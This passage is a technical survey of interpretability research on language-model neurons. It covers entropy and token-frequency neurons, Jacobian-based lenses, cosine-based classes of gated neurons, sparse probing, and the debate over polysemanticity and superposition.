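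*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that entropy neurons write almost exclusively into directions of the residual stream that hardly affect the logits. Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix ranks the stream's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and the amplification falls to almost zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with little effect on the logits. For each neuron in the last layer, the researchers calculated what fraction of its output vector's length lies in the bottom 12 directions. A random vector would score about √(12/768), or 0.125, and an ideal entropy neuron would score 1.

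They then checked whether these neurons really act through normalisation, by measuring the effect of each ablation in two ways. First, they set a neuron's activation to its average and recorded how much the loss changed (the total effect). Then they did the same but froze the normalisation, so that it divided by the size the stream had before the ablation (the direct effect). The share of the neuron's effect that passes through normalisation is

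1 − direct effect / total effect

If ablating a neuron changed the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with normalisation frozen, 80% of the neuron's effect would act through normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing normalisation made no significant difference for the random neurons but a substantial one for the entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect, which remains when normalisation is frozen, was only a small part of the total.

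This is good evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2 Small, and the researchers found a similar group of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. The label fits Pythia and Gemma less well, because only 30–40% of the neurons' effect passes through normalisation in those models, compared with about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Phi-2. Most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma must therefore happen in some other way.

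Llama 2 and Gemma have gated neurons, and Llama 2 uses RMSNorm rather than the older LayerNorm. The label "entropy neuron" can therefore be applied to current designs much more easily than OPT's "token detector", whose definition depends on activations of exactly zero.

The differences between models may partly come from dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions. They think this encourages entropy neurons to form, but didn't rule out that models can develop them without dropout.

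### What entropy neurons do on ordinary text

The causal test used the absolute change in loss, so it can't show whether entropy neurons help. To find out, Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small at its average and looked at individual tokens. With this cap, the model did slightly better on tokens it was already predicting correctly, and worse where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy" (making "Mesotherapy"), and the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaves in much the same way.

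A model can become overconfident when text repeats. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict that the same word will come next. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they capped the activation of neuron 11.2378 at its average over the first 100 tokens, and the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. With naturally repeated six-token phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

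They also disabled the induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling one head lowered the neuron's activation considerably, and disabling two more as well brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. So the neuron responds to something the induction heads produce. Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Copying is riskiest there, because a different name may follow the second "Mr." than followed the first.

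### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, moves closer to the overall token frequencies as its entropy rises. They then looked for neurons that control this shift.

In the frequency direction, each token's value is the logarithm of its frequency minus the average of these logarithms across tokens. A token with a frequency of 10% is 100 times as frequent as one with a frequency of 0.1%, so their values differ by log 100, or about 4.6. A neuron that adds 0.1 times this direction to the logits therefore raises the more frequent token's logit by about 0.46 relative to the other's.

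The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. It ablates a neuron, restores the part of the logits that lies along the frequency direction, and measures how much of the change in loss disappears. If most of it does, the neuron works mainly through token frequency. The test identified such token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, the strongest neurons had about 60% of their effect through this direction. The GPT-2 result is a little less certain because the model's training data isn't public, so token frequencies had to be estimated from a similar collection of web text.

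Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet when it is more active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that, on average, the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to those frequencies. The neuron's token scores alone would not show that it makes the model more cautious, because its effect on confidence also depends on what the rest of the model is predicting.

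### Neurons that switch attention heads off

An attention head's weights on the positions it reads from must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. In GPT2-medium, this nearly turns the head off, because for the median head, the vector it would copy from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

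Gurnee and colleagues proposed that some neurons control how much an attention head collects from other tokens by changing the weight it puts on the first token. For example, if a neuron in an earlier layer raises that weight from 50% to 90%, the share left for the other tokens falls from 50% to 10%, and the head collects a fifth as much from them.

To find candidates, they used the weights by which the head forms its query, the vector that it compares with a key at each position to decide where to attend:

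score = (W_Q w_out)·k_first

Here w_out is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, W_Q turns a stream vector into a query, and k_first is the key of the first token. A positive score suggests that the neuron makes the head less active, and a negative score suggests that it makes the head more active.

The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 was tested by deleting its contribution only from the input to that head, and only at the current position. An ordinary ablation would have removed the neuron's effect on everything after it. The head then attended less to the first token and its output became larger, as predicted. Five further examples came from later layers. These results support the label for those pairs of neurons and heads in GPT-2, but they don't show how common such neurons are or how much the model depends on them.

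We would learn nothing useful about these neurons from the unembedding matrix. Their output vectors matter because of how a later attention head uses them, and needn't favour any particular token.

### Reading a vector through the later layers

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer 5 as at the end of the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which tries to account for what the later layers do.

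A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It shows how much each number in the final residual stream would change if we slightly changed each number in the stream at an earlier layer. The J-lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same position or any later one. To read a vector h, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the usual normalisation and unembedding:

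lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The J-lens lists the tokens that a vector tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. If later layers usually turn one direction into another, the J-lens lists for the first direction the tokens that the second promotes. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. The J-lens averages sensitivities across prompts because those from a single prompt mix the vector's general tendency with effects specific to that prompt.

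Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors this way, and their argument that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once depends on these readouts. In their work on safety applications, they also chose neurons using the readouts, along with the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and an automated description of it.

The J-lens would still miss some of the neuron types above. It ends with the same unembedding matrix as the logit lens, so a vector that has almost no effect through that matrix gets nearly equal scores for every token. For an entropy neuron in the last layer, there are no later layers to correct for, and the lens is applied to the neuron's vector alone, so it doesn't measure how the vector changes the size of the whole stream. Attention-switching neurons are also difficult because what a head would have added varies from one text to the next, so the effects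 of turning the head off could largely cancel in the average.

The J-lens also describes everything in single tokens, but many concepts need several. The paper that introduced it describes extensions that can handle multi-token words and phrases. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts J-lens readouts for open models.

### Where the readouts lose accuracy

J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. These layers may not contain anything that the model could put into words, or the J-lens may miss such content because errors build up as the calculation passes back through many layers.

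*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) supports the second explanation. The R-lens changes how the sensitivities pass backwards through the model, in three ways:

- It treats the size used in each normalisation as a constant.
- It treats the curved part of an activation function as a fixed multiplier.
- It splits the credit for a gated neuron's activation evenly between the gate and the linear value. Ordinary gradients credit each of them with the whole product, which counts it twice.

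When a model is given the name Michael Jordan and asked about his sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4, whereas the J-lens first shows it at layer 20. To check that the model uses what the lenses show, the researchers took 30 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as working out that sushi comes from Japan before naming the country's capital, and removed the intermediate word's direction from the stream. On nearly all models, accuracy fell more when they removed the R-lens direction than the J-lens or logit-lens direction. At least some of the content is therefore present early, and the J-lens misses it. But the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested.

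Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another version, the J++ lens. They noticed that some positions in a text have very noisy sensitivities, which corrupt the average, so they sort activations into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. They also adopt the R-lens changes and filter out spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either of the others, but they describe the work as preliminary.

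Each of these lenses is still a single linear map per layer, so it gives a neuron's output vector the same reading in every context. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to sparse autoencoder entries, combining the inputs that activate an entry with the outputs it promotes, including its effects through later parts of the model.

An older lens can work better than a newer one on the small models where researchers first described many of these neuron types. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts by how highly each ranked the token the model went on to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It was also better at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task that should have suited the J-lens.

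The author, a self-described beginner, fitted the J-lens on at most 150 passages rather than 1,000. The main test also favours the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it were the last. Still, the result is consistent with the R-lens finding of no advantage on the smallest models. For a late neuron in GPT-2, multiplying by the unembedding matrix is probably still better.

These tests can also mislead anyone labelling neurons, because a lens can look accurate simply by ranking commas and other common tokens highly. Both lenses add the same constant bias to their scores at the end, and this bias has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. With only the largest 1% of its weights kept, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top answers across all 60 prompts, all generic filler.

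*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) draws a family tree of these methods and points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them. But the tests described here mostly read the whole residual stream at prompts where researchers already know which word to expect. They have no expected word for a single neuron's output vector. If two lenses give different labels to the same early neuron, researchers need to change its activation and see which words become more likely.

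## Labels based on how a neuron's input and output weights relate

A neuron that detects something in its input might add more of it, remove some of it, or write something different. Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons by this relation between input and output, using only the weights and no text. Their calculation takes less than a minute per model on one GPU, whereas storing the strongest activations of every neuron in OLMo-7B took them about 25 hours.

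### Three cosines and six classes

A gated neuron has three weight vectors: w_gate and w_in, which it reads with, and w_out, which it writes. The scheme compares each pair by its cosine:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Only cos(w_in, w_out) has a meaningful sign. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change what a neuron does. This leaves cos(w_in, w_out) unchanged but reverses the signs of both cosines that involve the gate, so the scheme uses only the absolute values of those two.

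Gerstner and Schütze describe the "again" neuron, 31.9634, in two ways that differ by such a flip, and it is a depletion neuron in both. In their 2025 description, its output vector points away from "again", while in GLUScope it points towards "again" and the activations have the opposite signs.

The scheme treats a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value is above 0.5, which gives six classes. In the table, one direction in the stream stands for "review is the next word" and another for "a verb comes next". The last column includes the atypical variants explained below.

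| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | \|cos(w_gate, w_out)\| | Example of what the neuron does when its gate is open | Share of OLMo-7B neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Detects "review" and adds more of it | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | If a verb is likely, strengthens whatever the stream holds for or against "review" | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Detects "review" and removes some of it | 0.24% |
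| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | If a verb is likely, weakens whatever the stream holds for or against "review" | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Detects "review", then adds it if a verb is likely and removes it if not | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it does not read | 54.6% |

The classes don't use cos(w_gate, w_in), because in textbook cases it follows from the cosines of w_out with w_gate and w_in. For example, if w_out is parallel to both w_gate and w_in, then w_gate and w_in are parallel to each other. In real neurons, the third cosine often can't be inferred this way. Suppose w_gate and w_in are at right angles and w_out points halfway between them. Its cosine with each is then about 0.71, so the neuron counts as enrichment even though w_gate and w_in detect different directions.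 Gerstner and Schütze call such a neuron atypical. Every class except orthogonal output has an atypical variant, and in OLMo-7B the atypical variants are the majority for both enrichment (236 of 260 neurons) and depletion (604 of 847).

### How much the threshold matters

Take an invented neuron with these cosines:

- cos(w_in, w_out) = 0.55
- cos(w_gate, w_out) = −0.45
- cos(w_gate, w_in) = −0.10

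With a threshold of 0.5, only the first cosine counts, so the neuron is classed as a conditional enrichment neuron. With a threshold of 0.4, both count and it is classed as an enrichment neuron, though an atypical one because its two input weight vectors are nearly at right angles. With a threshold of 0.6, neither counts and it is classed as an orthogonal output neuron.

Real neurons can be just as sensitive. Gerstner and Schütze studied one OLMo-7B neuron from each class in detail and published the cosines. Applying the other two thresholds to them gives:

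| Neuron | cos(w_in, w_out) | cos(w_gate, w_out) | Class at 0.4 | Class at 0.5 | Class at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 ("review") | 0.71 | 0.50 | Enrichment | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| 28.9766 ("well") | 0.60 | 0.41 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment | Orthogonal output |
| 31.9634 ("again") | −0.85 | 0.72 | Depletion | Depletion | Depletion |
| 29.10900 ("these") | −0.58 | −0.50 | Depletion | Conditional depletion | Orthogonal output |
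| 30.10972 ("when") | −0.42 | 0.58 | Depletion | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |
| 29.4180 ("there") | 0.07 | −0.41 | Proportional change | Orthogonal output | Orthogonal output |

(Before rounding, the second cosine is 0.5048 for the "review" neuron and −0.4992 for the "these" neuron, and the first cosine for the "well" neuron is 0.5982.)

Only the "again" neuron stays in one class. The sign of cos(w_in, w_out) is more robust than the class, since it doesn't depend on a threshold.

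"Orthogonal output" is also a misleading name for many of the neurons in that class. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine of two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 is therefore far from orthogonal. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines, they found no cluster around zero. Many of the orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centred on positive or negative values of cos(w_in, w_out), so they probably do some enrichment or depletion too.

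### How the classes change with depth

Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early layers and negative in the final layers. They use the term "input manipulation" for a neuron writing along a direction that it also reads. In early-middle layers, the most common form of input manipulation is conditional enrichment.

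In Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's representative example, 25% of neurons are input manipulators, and the share rises to about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons. The other 75% of the model's neurons are orthogonal output neurons, compared with 55% in OLMo-7B. The few input manipulators in late layers are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

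Some models depart from this pattern:

- In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, and then the share rises again to about 25% in each of layers 11 to 17.
- In OLMo-1B, 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons in layer 9 (17%) are conditional depletion neurons. Such neurons are much rarer in most of the other models.

The scheme assigns a class to every neuron, but over half are in the class for neurons that pass neither threshold. Labels based on output tokens cannot do this for every neuron. With strict cutoffs, Gerstner and Schütze could give only 2,735 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons a role such as prediction, suppression or partition.

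The two kinds of label partly overlap. Just over half of the typical depletion neurons in OLMo-7B are also prediction or partition neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons in the model, and both are conditional depletion neurons.

Gated models have enrichment in early layers and depletion in late ones, but the order is different in older models with plain neurons. In GPT-2, the neurons that write against their own input are mostly in earlier layers, and OPT's token detectors, which suppress the token that triggers them, are also in early layers. Oh and colleagues found a similar order in small GELU models that they trained. Almost no neurons in the early layers had output vectors that reinforced their inputs, but between a quarter and a half of those in the later layers did.

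### Double checking

In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles. Gerstner and Schütze argue that the two vectors can still detect the same concept, and they call this double checking.

This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, if w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1), the concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each weight vector. With these weights, the gate opens and the linear value is positive for only a quarter of all directions in the plane. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), this would happen for half of all directions. The neuron can therefore be more selective about when it adds its output vector if its input weight vectors are at right angles.

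For another quarter of directions, though, the gate is open and the linear value is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. This subtraction may be useful. For example, neuron 25.8607 in OLMo-7B activates on "Paris", and all three of its weight vectors relate to cities. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that if the gate opens but the linear value doesn't indicate that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes related readings such as the French government.

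The "there" neuron, 29.4180, is the clearest example among their six case studies. Its two input vectors have a cosine of only −0.03, but both match words such as "here", and the neuron activates most strongly on "here or", where "there" comes next. The "well" and "these" neurons are weaker examples because their input vectors are already fairly similar, with cosines of 0.48 and 0.50.

It isn't clear how common double checking is. Gerstner and Schütze think its usefulness may explain why so many neurons have input vectors at right angles, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too. The cosines would be much the same if training did nothing to align the two vectors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to take a random sample of neurons and check whether both input vectors of each neuron detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze chose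 their six case studies, all from the last few layers, because they expected those neurons to be interpretable.

### When the gate is nearly closed

Despite its name, a conditional enrichment neuron weakens what it detects when its gate value is slightly negative, because Swish is then negative too. For example, if the linear value is 1 and the gate value is 2, the neuron adds 1.76 times its output vector, which strengthens what it detected. If the gate value is −1 instead, it subtracts 0.27 times that vector, which slightly weakens what the neuron detected.

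The reversed effect is smaller, but it could occur much more often. If the gate value were 2 on 5% of tokens and −1 on the other 95%, the average of Swish would be

0.05 × 1.76 + 0.95 × (−0.27) ≈ −0.17

On average, this neuron would weaken what it detects, even though its weights make it an enrichment neuron and its strongest activations would support that label.

These numbers are invented, but there are signs that the problem is real. Using the GLUScope data, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between cos(w_in, w_out) and how often a neuron's gate value is positive. So the neurons that look most like enrichment neurons tend to have positive gate values least often.

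Oh and colleagues measured the average effect directly. Instead of a neuron's raw input weights, they used its effective input vector: how the activation changes when the residual stream changes slightly, averaged over a sample of text. They then took the dot product with the output vector:

m = (average effective input vector)·w_out

A neuron is opposed if m is negative and amplifying if it is positive. For plain GELU neurons, the weights alone are nearly as good, since they gave the same sign for 96–99% of neurons in two sizes of model that the researchers trained. In the largest, with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of neurons were opposed, compared with half before training. (This figure has no threshold, so we can't compare it directly with the shares in the six classes.)

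In the first layers of the gated model OLMo-1B, however, the two measures give opposite results. Judged by their weights, these layers appear to amplify what they detect, but by the effective measure they oppose it. OLMo-1B is one of the 12 models in which Gerstner and Schütze found enrichment in the early layers. For this model, at least, early "enrichment" describes what the neurons do when their gates are wide open, but not their average effect on the stream.

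### Do the classes correspond to jobs?

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons help models recall facts. Geva and other researchers argued in 2023 that models recall a fact partly by first writing concepts related to the subject into the residual stream. Conditional enrichment neurons are common at about the depth where this step happens, and their output vectors are similar but not identical to their inputs, so they could be adding something new. On this view, depletion neurons belong to a later stage of inference, in which the model removes information it doesn't need to predict the next token.

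Some individual neurons fit the idea. Neuron 4.10995 in OLMo-7B activates on "Massachusetts", and its output vector relates to both "Massachusetts" and "Boston". But its input vectors also relate to both, so we can't tell from the weights whether the neuron adds Boston to the residual stream or reinforces what was already there. Gerstner and Schütze also picked these extra examples unsystematically and examined most of them only quickly.

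The cosines aren't enough to determine what a neuron's output represents either. If cos(w_in, w_out) is 0.6, then 0.6², or 36%, of the output vector's squared length lies along the input direction. The other 64% could represent a related fact or something unrelated.

The 2025 paper left the causal tests to future work. For fact recall, researchers could ablate the conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers, then ablate the same number of other neurons from those layers and compare how many facts the model gets wrong. In September 2026, Gerstner, Schütze and two co-authors published a follow-up, *Weakening neurons*, with a subtitle that refers to these neurons' "outsize influence". According to Oh and colleagues, the follow-up sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones by comparing the same cosine with its value in mismatched pairs of weights. This provides a baseline,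 which the fixed threshold of 0.5 lacks.

In one of two experiments on models they trained, Oh and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among a layer's neurons partway through training and then continued training. Each output vector gradually turned to fit its new input vector, while the input vectors barely moved. This is good evidence that the model learns the relation between input and output vectors. The researchers also compared each output vector after the shuffle with the one that the same input vector had in a training run without the shuffle. When they shuffled early enough, the loss recovered fully even though the cosine similarity between these two output vectors levelled off at about 0.5, so the model doesn't need one particular pairing.

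In the other experiment, they reversed the output vectors of opposed neurons, and the model's predictions shifted towards common tokens. Opposed neurons may therefore help keep predictions specific, which would fit the idea that depletion removes unneeded information. Reversing a neuron is a harsher test than ablating it, though, because the neuron then adds what it used to remove. Most opposed neurons had little direct effect on the logits and acted mainly through later layers. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces so many opposed neurons.

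## Does a neuron carry one concept, several, or a share of many?

A neuron can be monosemantic (detecting one concept) or polysemantic (detecting several). A concept can also have a distributed code, in which many neurons each carry a small share of it. One layer can contain all three. These labels for representation type are separate from the relation between a neuron's input and output weights, which doesn't show how many things the neuron detects.

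In 2023, the evidence suggested that most neurons in language models were polysemantic, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that most neurons are readable after all. Critical replies followed within weeks. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one concept.

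### Sparse probing

A year before Gurnee's study of universal neurons, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, introduced a way to measure how many neurons a model uses for a concept. An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer. A sparse probe can draw on only *k* of them:

P(concept present) = logistic(w·a + b), with at most *k* nonzero entries in w

Here *a* is the list of the layer's neuron activations, *w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights and bias, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. If the probe works well with *k* = 1, a single neuron is enough to tell whether the concept is present.

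A layer has too many possible groups of *k* neurons to test them all, so the researchers usually trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and retrained. They repeated this with smaller and smaller groups, from 256 neurons down to one, for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Some concepts seemed to have their own neuron. One neuron fired on French text and almost nowhere else, and another fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Zeroing a French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. Doing the same in the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. A larger model can therefore have a neuron that looks dedicated to French without relying much on that neuron.

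The results were different for compound words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on phrases such as "social security" but not on either word alone, and found many that did so almost perfectly on the test phrases. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70M model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations would not have shown this, because 16 of the top 20 in a search of 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

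Together, such neurons can still identify a phrase. Suppose three neurons each output 1 on "social security" and on 100 other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their outputs sum to 3 for "social security" and to at most 1 for anything else. The researchers found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

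This shows that the information is available in the sum, but not that later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing offers limited insight into causes.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" also looked for superposition in the weights. A neuron in superposition should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it stays off unless the input closely matches its input weights. This combination was most common in the first quarter of the layers. But the universal neurons in GPT-2, which seem to be unusually specific, have it too. The combination may therefore show that a neuron is selective without showing whether it responds to one thing or many.

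### What a probe can miss

A probe can score well on a neuron that does several jobs. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) and recall (how many true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for paper titles, but more than half of its activations were on section titles. This can happen when paper-title tokens are much rarer in the full text than in the test set. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of paper-title tokens and 1% of all others. On a test set with 1,000 of each, its precision is 950/960, or 99%, and its F1 is 0.97. But if the full text contains 100 other tokens for every paper-title token, the neuron fires on 1,000 other tokens for every 950 in paper titles, so paper titles account for less than half of its activations.

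The opposite mistake is also possible. If one neuron performs poorly and several perform well, the cause may be superposition, but it may also be that the concept has parts. The following patterns are possible for the concept "athlete", or for the more specific "living female soccer player":

| How the layer carries the concept | Probe with one neuron | Probe with several | What the neurons fire on |
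|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated neuron | Good | Good | Athletes |
| A union of narrower neurons | Poor | Good | Each fires on one sport's athletes |
| A composition of broader neurons | Poor | Good | One fires on living people, one on women and one on soccer |
| Superposition | Poor | Good | Each fires on many unrelated things |

Representing a union or composition of concepts takes several neurons, even though each neuron has a clear meaning. Both patterns are realistic, since Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for individual sports, which could form a union such as "athlete", and neurons for a person's gender and for whether a person is alive, which could form a composition. The union is fairly easy to recognise because only one of its neurons fires for each athlete, but this check doesn't work for a composition.

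Model size complicates the comparison further. Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but a large model can also have several specific neurons where a smaller one has a single general neuron. For example, separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and Python constants might replace one neuron for text in capitals. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons, even though each one would be easier to describe.

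### Neurons that scored zero

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a discouraging result for interpreting individual neurons. In a one-layer model with 512 ReLU neurons, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The researchers suspected that focusing on the strongest activations had made neurons in earlier studies seem more specific to one concept than they were. They therefore divided each neuron's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and took examples from each. One researcher scored the examples without knowing whether they came from neurons or sparse autoencoder features. The scores, out of 14, reflected the researcher's confidence in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted the activations and output weights.

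The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median interval of an autoencoder entry scored 12. The entries also picked out concepts that no neuron did. For example, one fired on Hebrew text, but the researchers found no neuron with Hebrew among its strongest activations.

This was a careful test, but the sample was small (412 intervals from 162 neurons and entries), and a one-layer model with 512 neurons has little room for neurons dedicated to a single concept. The contrast between neurons and autoencoder entries also doesn't always hold in larger models. In the Gemma-2-2B comparison by Ye and colleagues, the two were about equally hard to interpret.

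### Is superposition the cause?

Superposition seemed to explain these results well. If each concept is rare, a model can use the same neuron for several concepts with little interference, because those concepts will seldom occur together.

But Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible. They explain this with a toy model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The input is A, B, C or D with equal probability, and each letter is followed by a different token.

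- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. For the other three letters, it has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The model does better if its neuron responds to two unrelated letters, so ordinary training for next-token prediction will favour this.

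Recent surveys are also cautious about attributing polysemantic neurons to superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and notes that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable entries even where there is no superposition. High interpretability scores for these entries are therefore weak evidence of superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), polysemantic units also develop in models with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

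Superposition could also exist in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The stream needs much more compression. In OLMo-7B, for example, 352,256 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that if the neurons were in superposition too, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

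Linsefors also points to VPD, a Goodfire method for interpreting a model's parameters, which found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. This evidence is indirect because it depends on VPD finding all the components that matter. Even if the 2026 results showed that individual neurons keep concepts separate, that would not imply that the residual stream does.

### Cammarata's audit and recursive generalization

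The audit behind the 90% estimate sorted the neuron poles of Qwen3-32B into three groups:

- Roughly 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata describes the audit as preliminary and the percentages as a rough guide. Counting poles rather than neurons makes the result look cleaner. If a neuron's positive activations concern sailing and its negative ones concern tax law, a traditional rater might call it polysemantic, but the audit would count two clean units. Counting poles separately is reasonable for gated neurons, because the two poles push the model's predictions in opposite directions, but it means the 90% can't be compared directly with older figures for whole neurons.

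According to Cammarata, most of what still looks polysemantic comes from recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, adds a closely related one as training continues, and may then add another related to the second. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated, but they are connected through "diy".

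If a network combines concepts merely because they rarely interfere, as superposition proposes, many other combinations would work about as well, and we could infer almost nothing about a neuron's other concepts from knowing one of them. Under recursive generalization, the other concepts should be close to the first, and checkpoints saved during training should show how the neuron reached them. Cammarata reports seeing this in every neuron examined over training, including in retrained image models.

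Cammarata also disputes the example that introduced superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which information about cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought later neurons recovered the car information. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and knows of no second published example. It is also unclear whether the model combines the activations of the three "social security" neurons, since an observer can add them up whether or not the model does.

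The training history of the "iy" neuron explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but that history may not help someone who has only the finished model. When the neuron fires, they still have to check the text or the other active neurons to tell whether "iy" or "do it yourself" caused it.

### How much do weak activations matter?

In Cammarata's audit, the Titanic neuron fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and the Trump neuron fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of the poles in the small samples examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues gave weak and strong activations equal weight, and Gurnee and colleagues warned that the strongest activations can hide most of what a neuron responds to.

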